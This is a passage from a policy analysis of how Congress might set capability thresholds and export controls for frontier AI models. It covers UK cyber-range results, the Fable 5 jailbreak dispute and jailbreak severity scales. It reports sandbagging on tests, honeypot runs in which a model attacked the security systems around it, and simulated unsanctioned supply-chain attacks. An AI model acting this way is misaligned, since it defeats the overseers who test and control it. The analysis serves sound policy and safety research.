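Nobody can observe these harms before a model is released, so testers have to measure abilities that could lead to them. OpenAI sets two levels. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before release. "Critical" means a model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. The bill sets no levels and requires each large developer to choose its own thresholds, so a restriction based on the bill's definition alone would still leave officials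 to decide what level of capability is too dangerous.

| Danger | OpenAI's "High" | OpenAI's "Critical" | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
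| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human intervention | Help with such a weapon that is not publicly available |
| Automated AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | No category of its own |
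| Loss of control | No level set; OpenAI studies several related abilities | No level set | Evading the control of the developer or a user, or committing acts such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight |

OpenAI's wording is the better starting point for a restriction because testers can test for the abilities it describes. Congress should copy that wording into law rather than refer to the company's framework, which OpenAI can change at any time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model had come close to the Critical cyber level.

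#### Biological and chemical weapons

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by this year models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results are worrying, but they do not show that a model meets OpenAI's High level, which concerns what a novice can achieve with the model's help. A novice may still fail to carry out a perfect protocol in the laboratory.

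A closer test would be a controlled trial. Novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, one group with the model's help and another with ordinary reference material. The model would meet the threshold if the group using it succeeded much more often. Such trials are slow and expensive, so officials could use the question-and-answer tests to decide which models need one.

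OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is hard to reproduce exactly because much of the web has changed. But if testers used today's tools as the baseline, each new model would add only a little to the last, and these small gains could eventually enable novices to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold.

The bill uses a different baseline, excluding information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that information was already available. Whether rival models should count towards the baseline is the central issue in weighing added risk.

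For the Critical level, testers could connect the model to an automated laboratory and see whether it can carry out a full production process with a harmless organism without human help.

#### Automated AI research

OpenAI tracks automated research because a model that speeds up AI development could produce new dangers faster than people can find and control them. Its wording works inside OpenAI but not in a statute, because a regulator cannot tell whether another company's model is comparable to giving "every OpenAI researcher" an assistant. The regulator also has no record of how productive those researchers were in 2024.

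A measurable sign of the Critical level is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks in OpenAI's example. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has to last several months before anyone can confirm it. By then the company would have gone through several generations of models.

A law could use a test in which the model and experienced engineers get the same unpublished research problems, with equal computing power and time, and reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them. The law might cover any model that matches the engineers on most of the problems without help. The test would show whether a model can do the work, but not how much it would speed up a whole laboratory.

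Leaving this danger out of the bill is defensible if Congress wants to restrict models only for direct harm. An export control is also poorly suited to some of the danger, since the acceleration may happen inside the American laboratory that built the model. Controlling the export of the weights makes more sense, because a foreign government that had them could run the same research itself.

#### Loss of control

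Loss of control is the hardest of the four to set a threshold for, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model may be able to break out of a test environment and never try. OpenAI's list for further research includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself, its ability to carry out long attacks without direction, its tendency to undermine safeguards, and "sandbagging", or performing differently in a test than in real use. Sandbagging would also make the results of every other test in this section unreliable, and OpenAI proposes either finding a way around it or assuming the worst plausible score.

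The usual test is a honeypot, a situation that offers the model a forbidden shortcut. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes honeypots built from very hard hacking exercises, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date.

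Four weeks later, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack gets into a target through software the target trusts.

Both findings may be right, because the two tests gave the model different incentives to misbehave. But if the threshold were "attempts unauthorised attacks in more than 10 percent of tests", whether the rule covered Astra would depend on who built the test. For now, a sensible wording would require both a dangerous ability, such as breaking into hardened systems, and repeated unauthorised behaviour across several independently designed tests. An export control is also a weak response to this risk, since a model that escapes its developer's control is just as dangerous when every user is American.

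### What the UK cyber ranges measure

Cyberattack is the danger with the best public evidence. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and rated the older GPT-5.6 Sol as High, as it had already rated other models. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical level.

Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But a model may have seen known flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

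These results are relevant to the first half of OpenAI's Critical definition, which concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems. AISI's cyber ranges are more relevant to the second half, which concerns a complete attack from a high-level goal. A range is a simulated network that a model has to break through on its own. AISI built harder ranges during 2026 as models beat the old ones.

#### April to December 2026

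The first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

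AISI had left a route through the network for models to find and gave them initial access. The network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part.

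The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute believed the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

The third range, Zero Energy, was meant to last, and the institute took five months to design, build and secure it. It simulates a company doing sensitive research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders did not plant a way in. The aim was to find out whether a model can discover an attack path by itself, according to the institute's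 technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models beat Zero Energy the first time the institute used it.

| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
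| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

#### How far the result goes

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other conditions. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but nobody watching and responding. It had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

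AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. In the next version, AISI will test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

Even so, AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a pass does not show the most a model can do. A failure does not show a model's limit either, and AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts.

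The most useful result for a drafter may be the gap between Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the two Astra models, which it had rated Critical. Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while the Astra models never failed it. The range therefore cleanly separates the two levels for these OpenAI models, but AISI has not yet tested other laboratories' models on it.

The conditions also show how much detail a legal threshold needs. If the law covered any model that can "break into a defended company network without human help", a developer could argue that GPT-6.2 Astra does not qualify, because nobody was defending the network and the model began partly inside. Officials could reply that automatic controls are a defence and that attackers often get initial access by stealing a password. Both readings are reasonable, so the law or its regulations should state the starting point, the defences,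 the goal, the human help allowed and the budget.

They should also state the number of runs. If the threshold were at least five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent would meet it by luck about 37 percent of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could also be partly luck. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is much stronger evidence, since it implies with 95 percent confidence that the model's true success rate is at least 78 percent.

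### Thresholds that age

In under eight months, the best public result went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a network with a planted weakness to 12 in 12 on a hardened one. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The institute also estimates the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, but a drafter can use it to gauge how long a numerical threshold might last.

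#### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to find and apply, but Congress's choice of what to measure matters because different measures become outdated for different reasons. A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power. Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

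A plain description of an ability stays valid longer. If it was dangerous in April for a model to take over a hardened network on its own, it is still dangerous in December, even if testers need a harder network to measure the best models. Restricting one model may become less valuable once several others can do the same, but a separate comparison with those models can account for that.

Measuring time and cost can keep a test useful after success rates stop distinguishing models. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished, but GPT-6.2 Astra did it for about 40 percent of the other model's price. A threshold could combine success with a cost limit, because many more people can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs $168,000.

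Testers can also add harder levels. The security company Irregular uses easy, medium, hard and elite challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved an elite challenge, so the test can still measure further improvement. The difficulty labels are less reliable than they look, though, because both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Congress should not tie a restriction to a label like "hard" without checking what it measures.

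#### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves without anyone amending it. The Diffusion Rule had one, since it stopped controlling a closed model once a more powerful open model existed. This avoids restricting American companies over abilities that anyone can download.

How long such a control lasts depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones. In 2025 evaluations by the AI Security Institute (AISI), open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and AISI later found a narrower gap. A closed model just past the threshold might therefore stay covered for only a few months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly, so an exceptional model could stay covered for longer.

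A relative threshold used alone could restrict harmless models and exempt dangerous ones. If every model were harmless, the best one might still face restrictions for being slightly ahead. Every closed model less capable than an extremely dangerous open model would be exempt. A law needs to start with a fixed description of the danger, and can then add a test for whether others already offer the same ability.

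#### Regularly revised thresholds

The third option is for Congress to describe the danger and have an agency revise the numbers. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to its coverage thresholds. An under secretary of commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for keeping or raising them.

AISI found that the length of task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold in the two years between reviews, from 16 minutes to about nine hours. Even at the older rate of one doubling every 8 months, it would grow eightfold. A new figure would then take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

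The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers, because more of them will pass any fixed threshold as hardware gets cheaper. But the bill also requires the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. The under secretary could publish a finding that 10^26 is now too high and have no power to change it.

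A better review would run every six months, allow changes in both directions, and start early whenever a model gets close to the maximum score on an official test. Ordinary rulemaking, which can take eight months, is too slow. Congress could let the agency replace a test quickly if the new one measures the same ability, and require full public comment before the agency changes which ability is tested. Officials could then replace The Last Ones with Zero Energy in a few weeks, but could not use the change to add a new kind of danger.

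### Public and classified thresholds

The case for classifying a threshold is strongest for cyberattack. The National Security Agency knows which American systems are weak and what foreign services can already do, and AISI may not. A benchmark built on that knowledge would probably be more realistic than a public one, but publishing it would show attackers where the weaknesses are. OpenAI's trouble with ExploitBench adds another reason for secrecy, which is that a model can do well on published test material because it has already seen it.

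These reasons again favour publishing the criterion and keeping the exercises secret. OpenAI's definition of Critical ability has been public since at least April 2025. AISI has published the general design of Zero Energy, along with success rates, times and costs, and still plans to test other companies' models on the range. Neither publication gives an attacker a usable weakness in a real network.

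A classified threshold also causes more problems than a classified test. If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell whether six more months of training will take its model past it, and an investor or a foreign customer cannot judge the risk of losing access. Under the order, as printed in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which favours laboratories already in regular contact with officials.

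Keeping some thresholds secret might still be justified. Suppose the agency learned that a foreign intelligence service lacked one skill, and the agency wanted to restrict any model that could supply it. Publishing that threshold would reveal what American spies knew. Congress could allow a classified supplement for such cases, as long as the danger falls within one of the public descriptions and the supplement is open to a court and to cleared staff at the affected company.

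For everything else, the government could make the public threshold concrete by releasing old tests. Keeping a test range secret has little value once models routinely beat it. Officials could publish it in full, with the scores of named models, and state that the current classified test measures the same ability against stronger defences. A developer whose model fails the old range could be fairly confident that the model is below the threshold, and one whose model passes easily would know to ask for an examination before setting a release date.

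## Weighing added risk and the strength of safeguards

With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network. An official who knows only this can't tell whether restricting the model would prevent any attacks. Attackers might do just as well with another model, or the safeguards on the public version might stop them. A standard therefore needs two tests besides a capability threshold. One measures added risk, which is the risk a model creates beyond that from tools people already have. The other measures how hard the safeguards are to get past.

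### Calculating added risk

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

H × (p₁ − p₀) > C

H is the size of the harm, p₁ is the chance that it occurs over some period if the model stays available, p₀ is that chance if Commerce restricts the model, and C is the cost of the restriction. The added risk is p₁ − p₀.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance that attackers will cause a $1 billion blackout next year if a model stays available, and that restricting the model would cost $10 million.

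| Situation | Chance if available | Chance if restricted | Expected loss prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the attackers' only route | 2% | 0% | $20 million | Restrict |
| The model adds a tenth of the risk | 2% | 1.8% | $2 million | Don't restrict |

The model is equally capable in both rows. In the second row, most of the attackers would succeed by other means, so the restriction costs five times what it saves. With these figures, a restriction saves more than it costs only if the model accounts for more than half of the 2 percent.

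#### Evidence for each number

Losses from past attacks on similar targets give a rough value for H, and power companies and insurers keep records of them.

The 2 percent figure is much harder to support. Capability tests can show that an attack is possible, and intelligence reports may show who wants to carry it out, but there are too few past cases to estimate how often such attacks happen. Officials should give a range and check whether the decision holds across it. If the true chance were 0.5 percent, the expected loss from the model would be only $5 million even if it were the only route to the attack, and the restriction would not be worth its cost.

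Testers can estimate the model's share of the risk by experiment. They would give the model and its rivals the same tasks, budget and human help, and give a control group ordinary tools. The result depends on which tools the control group gets. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this choice of baseline an open question. A statute would have to settle it, for instance by naming a date and including in the baseline everything the public could use on that date.

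The harm from an export control includes lost sales and the work that customers can no longer do. It should also include Americans' losses when a control on foreigners shuts out Americans too. Peter Swire, a law professor quoted by Scientific American, thinks blocking everyone, "Americans included", was the real goal in June.

The formula should count defenders' losses on both sides. If a hospital would have used the model to find and fix its own flaws, restricting the model leaves those flaws open to attackers who use other tools, which raises p₀. In a bad case, p₀ could exceed p₁, and the restriction would increase the danger.

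The table's figures also hold only if a restriction stops all the dangerous users. If half of them kept their access through false accounts, the $20 million in the first row would fall to $10 million and the restriction would only break even. The June letter, by contrast, stopped nearly everyone at a very high cost.

Expected loss is a poor guide to harms a country might never recover from. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 million, yet most governments would pay more than that to remove that risk. Congress could let officials give extra weight to the largest harms, provided they state how much weight they add.

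Nobody will know these numbers exactly. Writing them down would still show which one a decision depends on, and the developer could challenge it.

### Rivals with the same ability

The simplest version of the test would forbid a restriction whenever another available model can do the same thing. It would be easy to apply and would stop officials from singling out a company they dislike. But it would sometimes protect models that the government should restrict.

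Suppose attackers could cause the $1 billion blackout with either of two American models, but with nothing else. Restricting only one model would achieve little, because attackers would switch to the other, but restricting both would prevent the whole $20 million loss. Under the simple rule, each developer could truthfully cite the other's model, so the government could never restrict either one.

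Commerce should therefore assess American models with matching capabilities as a group and compare the group with the tools that would remain if it restricted them all. In June, if GPT-5.5 matched what the jailbreak got from Fable 5, Commerce would have had to justify restricting both models or leave both alone. Officials would find it much harder to use this rule against one company, since they would also have to restrict its competitors' matching models.

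A rival model also counts as an alternative only if attackers can access its dangerous ability. FAR.AI, a safety research group, measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

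A rule that counts every model attackers can break into as an alternative creates an awkward incentive, because the least careful developer sets the baseline and all the others can cite its model as a reason not to be restricted. Assessing American models as a group also helps here, because Commerce could start with the model that has the weakest safeguards. A model that only vetted customers can use, like Mythos 5, should hardly count as an alternative.

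The comparison should include time and cost. A competing model that needs a week of expert guidance to find a flaw does not match one that finds it in ten minutes. Hindsight can also distort the results, since a flaw is much easier to find when the tester has already pointed the model at the right part of the program.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

The alternatives that matter most are the ones the US government cannot withdraw. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights 11 days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, whatever the US government or Moonshot decides.

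Open models also refuse less often than closed ones. Scale AI, a data and testing company, gave several models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open model gave a violating answer 44 percent of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two under 1 percent.

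These figures measure how often the models answer requests, so they do not show that the open model is more dangerous. A weak model that answers every request may help attackers less than a strong model that they have to trick. An added-risk test needs to compare how much help attackers can get from each model, which depends on both its ability and its refusals.

#### What export controls can still reach

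Khawam argues that export controls work on open models only at the right chokepoints. If so, the best chokepoint is the American developer before it publishes a model, although a control there would face the strongest free-speech objections. After publication, Commerce can still regulate the American companies that supply chips or rent out the computing power needed to run a large model. Neither control would remove a copy already on a server in Moscow, and a Chinese laboratory that publishes its own weights isn't exporting anything from the United States.

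The government has considered other tools for Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the administration weighed an order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also considered using the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. These tools might protect American businesses from a compromised model, but they would not make it harder for an attacker abroad to use a Chinese model. They therefore barely change how much risk a rival American model would add.

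China's own policy could change how much risk a new American model adds. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open models. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, existing copies would stay in circulation but gradually fall behind, and each new American model would add more risk than before. ECRA already requires agencies to consider how a technology is developing abroad, but their assessment may be wrong within a year.

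#### Why the August framework leaves them out

Axios reports that the White House framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. One explanation is that the framework depends on cooperation. American companies submit closed models because they want the government's goodwill, which matters much less to a Chinese laboratory. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested another reason, that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

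Hoefer's point explains the treatment of Chinese models but not of American open models, because the developers of those American models could cooperate before release as easily as Anthropic can. The reported wording would allow such cooperation, since it concerns models already released.

Earlier review makes sense because publication can't be undone. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, and that it would be better to choose how to release each model based on its risks.

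OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss, an open model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High level.

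This is the right comparison for an open model because anyone who has the weights can train away its refusals, so its safeguards should get almost no credit. The result covers only the training methods that OpenAI tried, and nobody can recall the weights if someone finds a better method. A rule for open models should therefore require a margin below the threshold.

### The dispute over Fable 5's safeguards

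The developer of a hosted model like Fable 5 keeps the weights, and attackers have to get past its filters, so the strength of the safeguards matters a great deal. In June the two sides disagreed about how badly those safeguards had failed and how Anthropic responded.

#### The government's account

David Sacks said, as Rozenshtein reports, that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to act because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official told Lawrence that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust.

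The government's best argument, which does not depend on either description, is that if people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the public effectively had access to a model Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. Only the safeguards, therefore, made Fable 5 safe to sell.

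Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, cites a source who said the White House suspected that a "China-linked group" had gained access to Mythos Preview. If the source is right, that suspicion would also explain some of the officials' haste, but it concerned an earlier model with restricted access and is not evidence that Fable 5's filters were weak.

#### Anthropic's account

Besides arguing that GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws without any bypass, Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks many kinds of dangerous help.

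On June 30 Anthropic published more detail about Amazon's tests, in which Fable 5 had identified several flaws and in one case had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight other models it named could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

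Anthropic explained the bypass by saying that its filters block dangerous requests and also a band of probably harmless ones around them, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. A "minor" jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the margin, a "narrow harmful" one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported so far as minor.

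#### Which account the evidence supports

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Sacks's "cyber weapon" may well be the single piece of exploit code, since code that exploits a flaw is a step towards a weapon. But if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, restricting Fable 5 would take almost no capability away from an attacker.

Anthropic's tests are the most specific technical evidence that either side has published. But the company had an obvious interest in the result, and its post doesn't explain how it prompted the other models. If the testers told those models where to look, the comparison overstates what the models can do on their own. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, but Commerce could easily have contradicted a false statement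 about its own office.

The evidence is therefore fairly good that this jailbreak added little risk, but weaker on whether the same method could have unlocked something worse. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Officials could reasonably have treated the Amazon report as a warning and asked for more tests, but the report didn't justify cutting off every user while those tests took place.

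The alleged refusal to fix the problem matters less than Sacks suggested, because a developer's attitude affects how long attackers can exploit a flaw, not what they can do with it today. By June 30, Anthropic had a classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases.

#### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works at the startup Corridor, organised the cybersecurity experts' letter against the controls. On June 15, Fortune (2026) counted about 100 signatories from companies including Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. A day later, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) put the number at nearly 150.

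The signatories did not deny that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write working exploits. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that other models can too. They also wrote that it was dangerous "to pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" while adversaries advance.

These two arguments are in tension. If other models are just as good, defenders can switch and lose little. If Anthropic's models are much better, defenders lose a lot without them, but attackers would also gain a lot from using them.

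Considering the two models separately mostly resolves this. Fable 5's filters were meant to hold back the most dangerous abilities, so it gave an attacker little that GPT-5.5 didn't. Mythos 5 offered those abilities, but only to defenders Anthropic had vetted. The letter's case is therefore good for both models, especially Mythos 5.

The signatories know how defenders use these tools, and some work for Anthropic's competitors, so they probably didn't sign out of simple loyalty. But many are also customers who want the best product, and the number of signatories can't establish what classified intelligence contained. Stamos overstated the case when he told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Commerce did not restrict the other American models, and within two weeks it had let approved defenders use Mythos 5 again.

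#### Later tests

Most of the later findings favour Anthropic. FAR.AI's July results suggest that Fable 5 had some of the best safeguards on the market, but FAR.AI published them after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so they can't show how the June version would have done. Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence report in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that Fable 5 resisted most of their attacks, which used four families of automated jailbreak.

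In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman 2026) reports that the investigators obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A rule that let Commerce restrict any model with a working jailbreak would therefore cover much of the industry, as Anthropic had warned in June.

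### Grading a jailbreak

A standard must distinguish serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, and the usual measurements are not enough. Two systems can score about the same on refusing ordinary harmful requests and very differently on resisting attempts to trick them, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The share of attacks that succeed is also a poor guide, because it counts a trivial success the same as a disastrous one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents, found a case where no attack was counted as successful against a defence, but an agent still took an action outside its permitted scope.

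#### The published scales

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale shortly after Fable 5 returned, and SecurityBrief UK reported it on July 3. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
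- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero.

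On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would also score zero. Anthropic benefits from this result, and it wrote the scale after the dispute and made its main defence the first step. The step is still sound, since it applies the added-risk test to a single jailbreak. But researchers often demonstrate a bypass on something harmless, and a broad jailbreak shown only on an easy task would score zero. Testers should try the method on harder tasks before assigning a zero.

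Scorers can raise the result, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if they think the scale underestimates the real risk, but they can never lower it. This is sensible when a company is deciding what to repair first. In a statute, the second reason would let officials treat any jailbreak as critical, which would in effect restore the "unacceptable risk" standard.

Other organisations use different factors. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating in November that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The rating resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The agreement between this proposal and Anthropic's draft is a good sign, though the two are hardly independent because Anthropic belongs to the Forum.

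0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also treats a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more models. That is right for deciding how urgently the industry should respond. But the more models a jailbreak works on, the weaker a reason it is to put an export restriction on only one of them.

#### Five factors for a statute

Congress could use five factors, each of which testers can measure.

| Factor | What testers would measure | Sign of a serious jailbreak |
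|---|---|---|
| Breadth | How many tasks from a fixed set of attacks the same method unlocks | It works on most tasks, across several kinds of attack |
| Harm enabled | The hardest task the model completes after the bypass, compared with the best remaining alternative | The model reaches the legal capability threshold and the alternatives do not |
| Skill and effort | The time, money and expertise an attacker needs to find the method and use it | A novice can repeat it cheaply |
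| Detectability | The share of test attacks that the developer's monitoring catches, and how quickly | Monitoring misses most of them, or catches them too late |
| Time to repair | The days until a fix blocks the method and close variants of it | No fix is in sight, or the only fix disables ordinary work |

Detectability deserves more weight than the published scales give it, because attackers can keep trying. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that one attempt to get past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons has a 1.4 percent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51 percent of the time against Astra and 95 percent against Neon. If the developer noticed the pattern and closed the account after five attempts, those figures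 would fall to about 7 and 25 percent. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks, though an attacker with many accounts would be harder to catch.

Commerce should treat harm enabled as a precondition, not add it to the other four scores. In a sum, a jailbreak that is public and easy but barely useful could outrank a secret one that gives experts a major new weapon. If the jailbroken model does not reach the legal threshold, or attackers could do as much with the tools they would still have if the model were restricted, Commerce should leave the jailbreak for the developer to fix. Otherwise, it should use the other four factors to judge how likely an attack is before the fix. A narrow jailbreak could still justify a restriction if its one output were harmful enough, such as a working attack on an unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use.

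A test of safeguards should also count the harmless requests they block. Otherwise a developer could pass by refusing almost everything to do with security. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags more ordinary coding and debugging than the old one. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. Testers could run the same set of real defensive tasks before and after each repair and publish both results. If Anthropic and CAISI had done this in June, the public would know how much useful work the repair also blocked in stopping a jailbreak that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

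## Deciding what evidence is needed and who judges it

Even after testers measure a model's abilities, compare it with rival models and grade a jailbreak, officials may disagree about what the results prove. Congress therefore has to decide how sure officials must be before they restrict a model, what they must put in writing, and who settles the technical questions.

### How sure officials must be

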